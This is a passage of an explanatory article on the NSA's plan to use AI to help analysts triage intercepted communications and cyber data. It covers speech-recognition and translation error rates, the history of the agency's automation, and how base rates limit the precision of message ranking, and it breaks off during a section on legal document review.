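# The NSA's plan to use AI to help analysts sift its data

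## What the NSA said and what the agency does

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and other electronic signals. It also defends the government's most sensitive computer systems against intruders. Both jobs bring in more data than people can read, and the agency has long used computers to filter it. On 8 September 2026, David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said publicly that the agency wants AI to help its analysts review more of this data, and sooner.

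### The remarks of 8 September 2026

Imbordino was speaking at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington, an annual conference on government cybersecurity that drew over 3,000 people, according to the summit's *About the Summit*. He shared the panel with officials from the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Neither the organizers nor the NSA seems to have released a recording or transcript, and the summit's July draft program (Billington CyberSecurity Summit, 2026) lists no Five Eyes panel for that day. The available quotes come from two reporters, who quoted different sentences.

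Imbordino said in Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the agency is looking at "how to use an AI where we could triage so much more." Triage means sorting incoming material by how soon, and whether, a person should look at it. An analyst might read three of a morning's intercepted emails immediately, leave forty for later and never open the rest. Imbordino said that "volume has always been a problem" and talked of getting "to the nuggets," the few items worth having.

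The article's most striking claim, that AI will shorten work that now takes days or weeks, is mostly the reporter's paraphrase. The reporter wrote that analysts will likely use AI to evaluate scattered pieces of information "much more quickly" than current methods allow, and only those three words are in quotation marks. The subheading omits "likely" and puts "much faster" in quotation marks, though that phrase appears nowhere in the article's text.

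Geller (2026), in *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn*, covered the same day for the trade site Cybersecurity Dive. The longer quotations are in the version published by CIO Dive, a sister site. Imbordino said AI gives the agency a chance to cut through the "volume and noise" and reach the signal "a lot quicker." He described the future of analysis as looking at "disparate pieces of information" and arriving "much more quickly" at results people can act on.

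Defense One was probably paraphrasing this sentence, but the quoted version doesn't mention days or weeks. Imbordino may well have mentioned them just before or after. Still, the baseline for any later claim of a speedup rests on one reporter's summary. The words "is AI" are in square brackets in the quotation, which means that Geller supplied them and made AI the one doing the looking. In Defense One's version, analysts do the looking with AI tools. These are different plans, and software that ranks material for an analyst needs a different kind of checking from software that reads the material and draws conclusions.

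It is also unclear from the quotations which data Imbordino had in mind. Defense One presented them in the context of everything the agency collects, from foreign communications to the emissions of radar and weapons systems. Geller used them to illustrate how AI is changing cyber defense, where the "volume and noise" would be security alerts, logs and network traffic. Either or both readings could be right, since the cybersecurity directorate works with intelligence as well as defense.

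Imbordino does not name a system, a budget, a date or a measurement in either account. He did not identify the tasks that take days or weeks, or say how often an AI might miss something important. It is unclear whether analysts already use such tools on live intelligence, although the phrase "looking at how to" suggests the agency is still deciding. Rajiv Gupta, who heads the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, was bolder and credited AI with "a 10x, 20x, 100x type of improvement" in people's cybersecurity work. But CIO Dive reported no task or test behind those figures, and such a wide range is hard to treat as a measurement.

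The mood of the conference was more cautious than these lines suggest. In another session, Imbordino predicted that AI would become "a game changer for defense," but also said that "AI can't outrun the basics." By "the basics," speakers meant chores such as installing software fixes and retiring old equipment. Catriona Robinson, the head of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, advised organizations to be "swift but not hasty."

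Other NSA leaders had been making similar claims through the year. In January Joshua Rudd, then the nominee for director, wrote that AI lets the agency analyze information at unprecedented speed and scale and find threats that people alone would miss (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026). Rudd was writing as an outsider, while deputy commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. The passage begins with "my understanding is" and gives no figures. In August the deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Within a month of the summit, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026) covered an AI-focused reorganization of the whole agency.

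### Two missions in one agency

The NSA is a combat support agency of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. It also belongs to the Intelligence Community, the group of US agencies that do intelligence work. Rudd, whom the Senate confirmed in March 2026, runs both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which carries out military operations in computer networks.

The older and better-known mission is signals intelligence, which is drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals such as radar. Analysts may learn a commander's intentions from an intercepted call, or the type of an air defense system from its radar emissions. Much of the material is in foreign languages and dialects, and codes protect a good deal of it, according to the NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview*. The mission covers only foreign powers, organizations and persons, and international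 terrorists.

According to the NSA's *Customers Partners*, the agency's results go to recipients ranging from the President's office and the State Department to small teams of soldiers in the field. A diplomat preparing for talks next month may be content with a report that took a week, but a patrol under threat may need a warning within minutes. Saving "days or weeks" would therefore matter little for some of the agency's work and a great deal for the rest.

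The NSA's other mission is cyberdefense. The agency protects what the government calls national security systems, roughly the networks that carry classified information or that military and intelligence work depends on. It also helps protect the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the armed forces. According to the NSA's podcast page, its staff detect attacks, defend networks and pass declassified intelligence to private companies.

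Imbordino's directorate, which opened on 1 October 2019, "unifies NSA's foreign intelligence and cyber defense missions," according to the NSA's *FAQs* (2019). The two missions overlap because many of the people who break into American networks work for foreign states, which makes them intelligence targets. If intercepted messages reveal that a hacking group has rented a certain server, defenders can search their logs for any machine that has contacted it. In turn, a malicious file from a contractor's network can give collectors a new lead on who wrote it. In AFCEA's *Stealth in the Face of Adversaries*, Daniel McCormack, the directorate's chief information officer, argued in general terms that combining intelligence with cyber operations is powerful, a view to be expected from an official of the directorate.

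Imbordino has spent nearly 25 years in this kind of work and led the agency's election security effort from 2019 to 2021, according to Smith (2026) in *NSA Selects David Imbordino, Holly Baroody to Lead Cybersecurity Directorate*. He got the permanent post in mid-2026 after serving as acting head. By then, thousands of career staff had left the NSA after the Trump administration pressed it to shrink, according to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*. In his quoted remarks, Imbordino blames the volume of data and never mentions staffing, though having fewer people to handle the same flow of data would be an obvious reason to want faster tools.

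The allies on the panel have much the same problem. The Five Eyes grew out of a 1946 agreement between the United States and Britain to share signals intelligence, and its members now also exchange information on cyber threats. In June 2026 the heads of their cybersecurity agencies published a joint warning about AI, the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). Six officials signed for the five countries because the United States has two such agencies, and Imbordino signed for the NSA. The signers expected the most advanced AI models to transform both attack and defense within months. They urged organizations to use AI to find software flaws earlier, monitor unusual behavior and respond faster to incidents. The statement advises companies about their own networks and does not discuss intercepted communications.

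### From a question to a report

An NSA analyst's work starts with a question from elsewhere in the government, which the agency calls a requirement. The President's priorities reach the agency through the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, and departments also submit formal requirements. In the NSA's 2024 podcast episode *How We Found Bin Laden*, Natalie Laing said that somebody must have a requirement for a signal before the agency goes after it, and that the signal must be foreign.

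The NSA has described in general terms how it collects intelligence, in a published account of its legal authorities. Suppose the State Department wants to know whether a trading company abroad is buying missile parts for its government. NSA staff would first identify people or organizations likely to hold the answer, perhaps the company's purchasing manager. They would work out whom the manager deals with and who gives the orders. Then they would find out how these people communicate, by radio, email or telephone, and which networks carry the traffic. Finally, they would look for a weakness in those methods of communication and match their collection to it, or build a new means of collection if none fits.

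The agency needs a selector to pick one person's messages out of a network that carries millions. A selector is an identifier, such as a phone number or the purchasing manager's work email address. The choice matters because an outdated address yields nothing and a shared one also brings in strangers' mail.

Analysts also rely on metadata, which is data about a communication rather than its content. For a telephone call, it includes the two numbers, the time and the duration. If a manager called a shipping agent nine times in the week before a freighter sailed, the metadata would show the calls even if no one had listened to them. The NSA says it uses such records to map the contacts of terrorists, for example, and then to collect content more narrowly.

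Most collection abroad takes place under a presidential order, Executive Order 12333. A separate law, Section 702, covered collection from US companies until it lapsed in June 2026. The raw data is rarely ready to read. People or software must decrypt it where possible, turn speech into text and translate the result.

Only then can the analyst run a query, a search of data already collected. (In surveillance law, "query" means more narrowly a search that triggers specific rules.) A query might ask for every message of the past six months that contains the freighter's name. Suppose 2,000 messages come back, most of them about port fees. The analyst then has to triage them, and the NSA's interest in automating that step did not begin with Imbordino. In GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, Segal, a researcher at the agency, explained the idea using a large pile of documents,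 a few of which hold something important while others are completely irrelevant. The software is meant to bring the important ones to the analyst's attention.

The reading that follows triage is harder to describe as a procedure. The analyst has to decide whether the "Karim" in one message is the same man as the "Mr. K." in another, and whether "pumps" refers to actual pumps or is code for something else. An invoice may fit an irrigation project as well as it fits the missile theory. Part of the answer may be in a message collected months ago for another purpose, in a radar reading, or at another agency. Imbordino's phrase "disparate pieces of information" fits this stage better than it fits triage, and this stage could plausibly take weeks.

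Finally, the analyst writes a report, under standards meant to keep the analysis objective, and the agency sends it to the people who asked for it. Rudd told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that feedback from these recipients should be a key benchmark for the agency's collection. Rudd also understood that the NSA has technical tools for assessing the value of what it produces, but did not describe them. If the agency measures what AI adds to its reports, the numbers probably come from those tools, and they are not public.

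Analysts could use recent AI, mainly language models, at almost any of these points. A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can translate and summarize documents and answer questions about them. It could write a one-page English summary of a forty-page shipping contract in Persian and answer a question about who pays for the freight. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as search to carry out a task in several steps, without a person specifying each one. If an analyst asked which ships the trading company used last year, an agent might search the collected messages for ship names, look up each ship in a port register, discard those that were elsewhere at the time and draft a list. The analyst would receive the list in minutes, but would have to go back over the agent's steps to check it. If the agent had confused two ships with the same name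 early on, the wrong ship would still be on the list, with port records to support it.

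## How intercepted signals become searchable text

An AI agent that searches the NSA's collected messages for ship names can find only the names that other software has already turned into text. Suppose the purchasing manager from the missile-parts inquiry phones a freight broker and says, in Egyptian Arabic, "Tell Karim the pumps leave on Tuesday." An hour later, the manager emails the broker a scanned invoice. The call is audio, the invoice is an image, and all of it is in a language the analyst may not know.

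The NSA has published only an outline of how it turns intercepted signals into searchable text. Most of the detail comes from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013. Those on speech and translation date from about 2003 to 2013, so they are a better guide to the agency's abilities before modern language models than to its current practice.

### Collection and filtering

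Until June 2026, the NSA could get the email from the manager's provider if the provider was an American company. The government's booklet *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* describes the procedure. Staff researched whether the user of an address was a foreigner abroad who was likely to communicate foreign intelligence. Three specially trained analysts reviewed the proposal to target that person, and the government then compelled the provider to hand over the account's messages.

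The agency misses anything the manager sends from an account it doesn't know about. It also misses an email between two other people that mentions the manager's address. The government stopped collecting such messages under Section 702 in 2017, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

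The phone call may never pass through an American company, in which case the agency has to tap a link abroad that also carries many other people's calls. In *Dealing With a ‘Tsunami’ of Intercept*, an article in the agency's internal newsletter, Kulman (2006) explained that the NSA could find huge amounts of data, much of it unwanted, but had "severely limited capability to send material forward." Equipment at the collection point therefore had to filter the data, which for calls meant comparing phone numbers with a list of selectors and forwarding the matches. If the manager's number is on the list, the equipment forwards the recording with its metadata, but if the manager has borrowed a driver's phone, nothing matches and the call is lost regardless of what was said.

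Kulman worked in the NSA office for human language technology, the agency's name for software that handles speech and text. The office wanted to depend less on phone numbers. It was about to demonstrate a prototype that identified the language of text as fast as the network link carried it. It was also investigating ways to scan all voice traffic for keywords before selecting any of it by phone number. With such a scan, the agency might have kept the call from the borrowed phone because it contained the word "pumps". It is unclear whether the agency ever built a system that could do this.

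### How much there is

The best official figure counts targets rather than messages, and a target might send ten messages a year or ten thousand. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024 and 268,590 in 2023. The office counts two addresses as two targets unless it knows that one person uses both, so the number of people is probably lower. Only 24% of the NSA's reports in 2025 contained any Section 702 information, according to the government's booklet, so the count doesn't cover the collection behind the rest.

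The public numbers for that collection are old. XKEYSCORE stores intercepted internet traffic on servers at the collection sites and lets analysts search it. The Intercept's *XKEYSCORE* (2015), based on the Snowden documents, put the system's database at tens of billions of records. As of 2009, the servers kept the content of messages for three to five days and the metadata for 30 to 45 days. Under those limits, an email from Monday that nobody had picked out would be gone by Saturday. An analyst who learned of the broker's address two weeks later could see that the manager had written to it but could not read the message. Storage has become much cheaper in the 17 years since, and traffic has grown, so today's limits could be longer or shorter.

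The clearest figure for voice is 20 years old. *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!* (Picone, 2006) announced VoiceRT, a system the agency had designed to index a million "cuts," or pieces of recorded conversation, a day in Baghdad. The real traffic there may have been quite different.

### From sound to words

Before anyone can transcribe the manager's call, software has to detect speech in the recording and identify the language. The NSA had tools for both by August 2006, according to another of Kulman's articles, *Human-Language Technology — Everywhere* (2006). If the software gets the language wrong, the transcript and every step that relies on it are ruined, because a recognizer for Persian will turn Arabic speech into Persian words.

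A modern speech recognizer cuts the sound into overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures how much energy each slice has at each pitch. A neural network trained on many hours of recordings with correct transcripts converts these measurements into probabilities for letters or pieces of words. The recognizer then uses these probabilities to pick a likely text.

Speech recognition systems differ mainly in the final step, producing the text. An "encoder-only" system outputs the letters for the whole recording at once. An "encoder-decoder" system produces the text piece by piece, basing each piece partly on the words before it. Newer systems use a large language model to write the text. Context helps a system recognize a mumbled "Tuesday" after "leave on," but it can cause errors in names because it favors common words over rare ones.

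A recognizer's design also affects how much hardware it needs. In *PazaBench*, Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) ran 52 publicly available recognizers on 39 African languages and timed them on a single high-end graphics processor. One of the most accurate, which uses a language model, transcribed 7.5 hours of speech per hour. An encoder-only system from the same family was somewhat less accurate but transcribed 128. If each of VoiceRT's million daily cuts lasted a minute, which is only a guess, the agency would need about 93 such processors for the slower system and 6 for the faster one. It would probably need fewer, because the researchers fed in one recording at a time. Either number would be a modest purchase for a government agency, so computing power is unlikely to limit transcription now.

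Accuracy is harder to buy. Researchers score a transcript against one made by a careful human. They count the words that the recognizer replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I), and divide by the number of words in the human transcript, N:

**Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N**

In English, the manager's sentence "Tell Karim the pumps leave on Tuesday" has seven words. If a recognizer outputs "Tell cream pumps will leave on Tuesday," it has replaced "Karim," dropped "the" and added "will." Three errors in seven words is an error rate of 43%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can pass 100%, and the error rate and the share of correct words can add up to more than 100%. In one test by ISIP, a speech research group, the error rate was 49.3% and 54.8% of the words were correct.

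The formula weights every word equally, so a missing "the" counts as much as a missing "Karim." For Chinese and other languages written without spaces, researchers usually count characters instead of words.

### Error rates in 2026

Most older speech recognition tests use recordings of people reading sentences aloud rather than talking as they would on the phone. For *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 690 hours of speech from YouTube, favoring spontaneous conversation, and had people transcribe it. The collection includes 20 hours from each of seven Arabic-speaking countries and 10 hours for each of six Chinese dialects and six English accents. The researchers then tested leading commercial and open systems on it and, for comparison, on older collections of read speech.

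To test speech recognition in languages with little training data, Muchai and colleagues combined six public collections into a set of 199,438 recordings. In *Nufo*, a smaller project, Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026) assembled 174 hours of speech in Ewe, a West African language with millions of speakers, and used it to further train existing speech recognizers.

| Speech | Lowest error rate | Source |
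|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic, read aloud | 8% of words | Tu and colleagues |
| Egyptian Arabic, spontaneous | 37% of words | Tu and colleagues |
| Moroccan Arabic, spontaneous | 51% of words | Tu and colleagues |
| Syrian Arabic, spontaneous | 14% of words | Tu and colleagues |
| Scottish English, spontaneous | 24% of words | Tu and colleagues |
| Gan Chinese, spontaneous | 43% of characters | Tu and colleagues |
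| 39 African languages (median) | 32% of words | Muchai and colleagues |
| Ewe, after extra training | 38% of words | Keli and colleagues |

The drop in accuracy from read to spontaneous Egyptian Arabic is even steeper when the same system is tested on both. Meta's OmniASR had the lowest error rate of any system on the read sentences, at 8%, but its error rate on the YouTube conversations was 52%. The two tests differ in background noise, dialect and how often speakers talk over each other, among other things, so it's hard to say how much each contributes. Still, a buyer who had seen only the read-speech score would have badly overestimated how well the system would do on the manager's call.

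The African median also makes the field look better than it is. In Muchai and colleagues' ranking of 52 systems, two families of recognizers built to cover very many languages take the first eleven places, and the twelfth system gets 96% of words wrong. Nineteen of the 52 had trained only on English, which explains some of the failures lower down. General-purpose models did even worse in a small test from Ghana, *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026). Recognizers dedicated to Dagbani, Ewe or Twi had error rates of 54% to 75%, but Google's general model Gemma 3n exceeded 100% on all three languages. It reached 344% on readings from the Dagbani Bible because it added far more words than the speakers had said. Each data set had only 50 recordings, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. But *LoASR-Bench* (Chen, Gao and colleagues,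 2026) also found that the latest speech models built on language models perform poorly on such languages.

These rates are probably somewhat out of date. Tu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-4o Transcribe, and Google and OpenAI have since released much stronger general models. Muchai and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download.

### Intercepted calls

None of these recordings is an intercepted phone call. An ordinary phone line cuts off the high frequencies that help distinguish an "s" from an "f," and a recording may merge both speakers into one track. *SIRDCC Speech Technology WG assessment of current STT technology* (2009), a secret British paper, provides the most direct public measurement of the difference. The working group drew on the experience of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, and on NSA experiments.

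The NSA had trained a recognizer on public recordings of American English. When it tested the recognizer on American English from its own monitoring of US government communications, the error rate was about 20 percentage points higher. Training on the agency's own material removed about 13 of those points, and the group could not explain the other seven. On British intercepts, 56 hours of speech with mostly Northern Irish accents, the best of three commercial systems had a word error rate of 60% and the worst 101%, which is possible because inserted words count as errors. The group suspected that the merging of the two speakers partly caused the errors.

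A current recognizer would surely do better on those calls, but the gap between public tests and real intercepts may well persist, and no newer measurement of it seems to be public. The NSA also reported in *How Is Human Language Technology Progressing?* (2011) that noisy radio recordings "seriously degrade" its tools, and that training data was lacking for Pashto and Persian.

The agency has an advantage over the academics because it can train on its own intercepts. NSA's *Building Human-Language Technology* says developers had to make classified training sets out of whatever the agency had collected. This was expensive; the British group put the cost of careful transcription at about £1,500 per hour of speech. But after training on the Northern Irish calls, the recognizer got "craic," Irish slang for fun or news, right 94% of the time. So the NSA's error rates may be lower than the public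 ones for a dialect it has followed for years, but higher for a new target on a bad line.

### Translation

The call is now Arabic text with errors. The email was already text and needs no transcription, which makes email much easier to search than speech. The email's scanned invoice needs optical character recognition, software that turns a picture of writing into letters. If a smudged 3 comes out as an 8, an analyst who searches for the invoice number will miss the invoice.

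A modern translation system is trained on millions of sentences paired with human translations. It converts the whole Arabic sentence into numbers that represent its meaning in context, then generates English one piece at a time. Translations are harder to score than transcripts because a sentence can have many good translations. A common measure, BLEU, counts the short runs of words that the output shares with a human version. A single wrong name in an otherwise good text barely changes the BLEU score or the word error rate.

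Names are a particular problem in Arabic because writers usually leave out short vowels, there are no capital letters, and a name like *Karim* is also the ordinary word for "generous." A system could turn "Tell Karim" into "Tell the generous one." Even if it recognizes the name, it has to choose between Karim, Kareem and Kerim. Technical words cause trouble too. In 2004, the NSA was having specialist word lists made in at least five languages to help its translation software with material on biological weapons, according to the agency's *SID and RAD to Develop Lexicons in Five Languages* (2004).

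Translation can also hide transcription errors. Anyone who reads Arabic would notice a garbled Arabic transcript, but the English translation may be fluent, giving an analyst who knows only English no reason to doubt it.

### A misheard name

Software makes the results searchable by building an index like the one at the back of a book. For each word, the index lists the messages that contain it. If the speech recognizer transcribed "Karim" as "cream," the call is indexed under "cream," "pumps" and "Tuesday." An analyst who searches for "Karim" will find the email, if the manager mentioned him there, but not the call. The analyst can't tell from the search results whether the recognizer got his name wrong or nobody said it on a call.

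The British assessment includes a similar example, a call in which the speaker mentions Derry and says he expects a call on Thursday morning. The maker's original version of the recognizer produced nonsense. After retraining, it got "call maybe" and "morning" right, but it replaced Derry with "on the fariones" and lost "Thursday." An analyst searching for "Derry" would have missed the call, and searching for "morning" would have returned it along with a large share of the other calls. Derry wasn't an especially hard word for this system. It is on the list of the hundred words that the system recognized best, though it came up only three times.

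If a recognizer misses 37% of words, and names are no harder than other words, a name spoken once has a 37% chance of being missed. If the name is spoken three times and the errors are independent, the chance of missing it every time is 0.37³, or about 5%. Repetition probably helps less than this calculation suggests, because rare names tend to be harder than everyday words, and a recognizer that turns "Karim" into "cream" once is likely to do it again for the same speaker on the same line.

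Analysts have other ways to find the call. The metadata still records that the manager called the broker. Analysts can also search by a speaker's voice, which doesn't depend on the transcript. According to The Intercept (2018), the NSA used a voiceprint of the al-Qaeda leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi to identify him in recordings posted online. The index can store sounds as well as words. "Karim" and "cream" sound alike, so a search by sound would probably find the call, and so would a search that tolerates a wrong letter or two, but these searches would also return conversations about cream. Muchai and colleagues' results suggest that tolerating small errors is useful. Their top-ranked system got 34% of words wrong but only 9% of characters, which means that many of its wrong words were close to the right ones.

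Another remedy, used by GCHQ, was to adjust the recognizer in advance to expect certain words or strings of digits. The working group judged the transcripts to have no value without this adjustment. With it, GCHQ reliably detected telephone numbers spoken by Caribbean drug traffickers, using a recognizer whose standard error rate was over 100%. A search for a particular term can therefore succeed even when the transcript is poor. But someone has to know the term beforehand, and nobody would have listed Karim before learning that Karim mattered. GCHQ also had trouble persuading analysts to suggest search terms.

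### Searching in English

An analyst who can't read Arabic also has to work out what to type. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, worked on this problem in two stages. Its Babel program, announced in 2011, was meant to let researchers quickly build speech search for any language. They received packs of recorded speech, including phone calls, and each year had to build a system for a surprise language with limited time and data. IARPA's *Babel Overview* (2011) listed finding spoken terms as the main test and word error rate as a measure to use only "when appropriate," which fits what GCHQ had learned from the drug traffickers.

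A second program, MATERIAL (Machine Translation for English Retrieval of Information in any Language), started in 2017. According to The Debrief's *A new AI program uses machine learning to decrypt intelligence documents*, its main goal was a system that takes an English query and finds relevant speech and text in languages with little training data.

There are two basic ways to let analysts search foreign-language transcripts in English. The system can translate the query, so that "pumps" becomes an Arabic word to look up in the transcripts. But a one-word query has no context, and "pumps" can also mean shoes. Or the system can translate every message into English ahead of time and search the translations. The surrounding sentence then helps settle the meaning, but a translation error affects every later English search. Current language models make both ways easier, and they can also compare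 a query with a passage by meaning, so that a search for "shipment" finds "the pumps leave on Tuesday." They can't recover a name lost in transcription unless they go back to the audio.

The NSA had wanted cross-lingual search well before MATERIAL. In an August 2006 memo, published in 2015, its staff planned "cross-lingual queries" for sites with no expertise in a given language.

### What the NSA had automated by 2013

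In 2026 Imbordino talked of getting "to the nuggets." The editor of the 2011 NSA newsletter article on language technology used the same word, describing tools that automatically find "the most promising nuggets" in voice collection and save linguists "countless hours." As far as the leaked documents show, the agency had by then automated nearly every step of the manager's route into the index, at least for some languages.

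Machine translation has the longest history. A Russian–English system at a US Air Force base in 1964 was one of the first in operational use, according to Pedtke (1997). The NSA set up its own machine translation center in the late 1990s. By December 2003 the center covered more than 60 languages, and its main product, CYBERTRANS, had made over a third of a million translations, according to NSA's *‘Dr. Dave’ Receives IC Medal for Machine Translation Center Work* (2003). The newsletter called the quality "at least adequate for scanning and filtering (triage)," so the agency presumably still relied on linguists for anything important.

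The NSA's headquarters had used a commercial speech recognition system called Byblos since about 1999, according to the British working group. In 2004 the agency introduced RHINEHART, a tool for finding words in recorded calls. According to Picone, it could check new calls against lists of words as they came in, or search through months of old ones. In Picone's example, Persian-speaking analysts searched for "negotiations" or "America" and found an important call about the formation of Iraq's new government. VoiceRT followed in 2006. A system apparently called SPIRITFIRE, which could handle more data, later replaced it, according to The Intercept's *The Computers Are Listening*. By 2008 another tool could automatically transcribe foreign news broadcasts in six languages and translate them into English.

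By August 2006, Kulman wrote, many analysts were using such software without knowing it. It had already sorted their queues and labeled some messages as promising and others as probable junk. The tools then available included speaker search, translation from over 70 languages and character recognition for most Roman, Cyrillic and Arabic scripts. Kulman's *Human-Language Technology in Your Future* (2006), from the month before, listed coming technologies, including software that would give a specific answer to a question in plain language. Of the technologies on that list, this one most resembles what language models now do, and the August list of available tools doesn't include it.

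These accounts need some discounting because the people who wrote them often ran the programs, and they offered success stories without error rates or counts of missed calls. The British group was less impressed and expected the operational benefit of speech-to-text to stay small in the short term compared with tools that tell speakers apart or identify them. Dan Kaufman, an official at the Defense Department's research agency, told The Intercept in 2015 that automatic transcription of phone conversations was "super hard" and that "we are not very good at that."

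It is also not known how widely the NSA used these techniques. According to The Intercept (2015), the Snowden documents describe the ability to turn speech into text "but not the extent of its use." Robert Litt, then the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, wouldn't confirm that the techniques existed, according to a companion article in The Intercept (2015).

In the 2006 memo on cross-lingual queries, staff predicted that one analyst would be able to sort through millions of cuts a day and look only at the few that mattered. They wrote that the new tools could let the agency increase collection by orders of magnitude "without further stressing the analyst population." If that happened, the earlier round of automation helped create the volume that Imbordino now wants AI to reduce.

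## Ranking messages when very few matter

The NSA staff who predicted in 2006 that one analyst could sort through millions of calls a day were counting on software to pick out the few important ones. Such software scores each message by how likely it is to be relevant to a question, then ranks the messages by score or flags those above a cut-off. The agency has not published how well its current tools do this. Lawyers, who also need to find a few relevant documents in very large collections, have published measurements of similar tools, and a leaked NSA presentation from 2012 gives error rates for one of the agency's programs.

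### Four ways to score a message

The oldest method is a keyword rule. An analyst on the missile-parts inquiry might ask for every message that contains "pumps" and either "Karim" or the freighter's name. The rule is quick to run and easy to explain afterwards, but it misses a message that calls the pumps "the goods" and returns an invoice for irrigation pumps signed by anyone named Karim. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reports that American lawyers relied on keyword searches in the early 2000s and began to use machine learning in the 2010s.

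A trained classifier learns from messages that people have labeled relevant or irrelevant. It gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in the relevant messages and negative if it is less common. To score a new message, a simple classifier adds up the weights of the message's words and converts the sum into a probability. "Freighter" might raise the score and "irrigation" lower it. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes how training in legal work often continues throughout the review. The classifier picks a batch of documents (typically a few hundred), a reviewer labels them, and the classifier retrains and picks the next batch. A trained classifier can find clues that nobody thought to list, but it works poorly at the start of an inquiry, when the analyst may have only two or three relevant messages to train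 it on.

Software can also score messages by similarity. A neural network converts each message into a list of several hundred numbers, and messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares each new message's list with that of a message known to matter, or with the average of several. A common measure treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. One example is enough to start, and new messages don't have to use the same words as the example. But farmers arranging a delivery also write about pumps, ships and dates, so their messages may score almost as high as the purchasing manager's.

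Finally, a language model can judge each message against a written description. The analyst might write that a message is relevant if it concerns parts that could go into a missile, even under a code name, and irrelevant if it concerns pumps for a farm. The model reads the description and the message and returns a label such as "highly relevant" or "marginal," often with a reason. It needs no labeled examples and can apply distinctions that are hard to teach through examples. But it needs far more computing per message than the other methods, so an agency would probably run a method that needs less over everything first and give the language model only the messages that remain.

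### The effect of the base rate

Whichever method an analyst uses, the result depends heavily on how rare the relevant messages are. The base rate, *b*, is the share of all messages that are relevant. Recall, *r*, is the share of relevant messages that the system finds. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of irrelevant messages that it flags. These three rates determine precision, the share of flagged messages that are relevant.

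Out of *N* messages, *bN* are relevant, and the system finds *rbN* of them. The remaining (1 − *b*)*N* are irrelevant, and the system flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is the relevant flagged messages divided by all flagged messages, and *N* cancels out:

**Precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))**

Suppose the agency has 10 million messages, of which 1,000 are relevant to the missile inquiry, a base rate of 0.01%. Suppose its software has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It finds 900 of the relevant messages, but it also flags 99,990 of the 9,999,000 irrelevant ones. The analyst gets about 100,900 messages, of which about 0.9% are relevant. Reading them all at a minute each would take nearly 1,700 hours.

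For half of the flagged messages to be relevant, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or one mistake in about 11,000 irrelevant messages. Improving recall would hardly help, because even if the software found all 1,000 relevant messages, precision would rise only to 1%. The same arithmetic applies to alerts about network intrusions.

Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, is misleading when very few messages matter. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) gives the example of an algorithm that is 99.9% accurate but still misjudges 10,000 people in a population of 10 million. In the missile inquiry, software that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate.

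Ranking helps somewhat, because the analyst can start at the top, where precision should be highest, and stop when time runs out. But an analyst who has time to read only 300 messages won't see a relevant one ranked 60,000th.

The more powerful remedy is a second pass over the flagged messages, perhaps by a language model. Suppose it keeps 95% of the relevant messages and 2% of the others:

| Stage | Relevant | Irrelevant | Share relevant |
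|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| After the first pass | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| After the second pass | 855 | about 2,000 | 30% |

The analyst now has about 2,855 messages to read, a manageable number. But the two passes lost 145 relevant messages, 100 in the first and 45 in the second.

The calculation assumes that the second pass rejects the first pass's false alarms as easily as it would reject any other irrelevant message. It probably won't. Messages about lunch and football are already gone, and the 99,990 false alarms are the ones that looked most like missile business. If the language model is taken in by the same features and keeps 20% of them, the analyst gets about 20,850 messages, of which only 4% are relevant. In the extreme case, where both passes make exactly the same mistakes, the second removes no false alarms at all. (The overlap has one small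 benefit. The relevant messages that survive the first pass are probably the more obvious ones, so the second pass may lose fewer than 5% of them.)

### Measurements from legal document review

In an American lawsuit, each side has to search its files for documents the other side requests. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two ways to do this, using 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document counted as relevant only if it bore on whether the company had followed federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. One review used aiR, a language-model tool from the software company Relativity. For the other, a team of 24 people read documents in an order chosen by a trained classifier. To provide a standard for scoring both reviews, one expert read 1,000 randomly chosen documents and judged 73 relevant.

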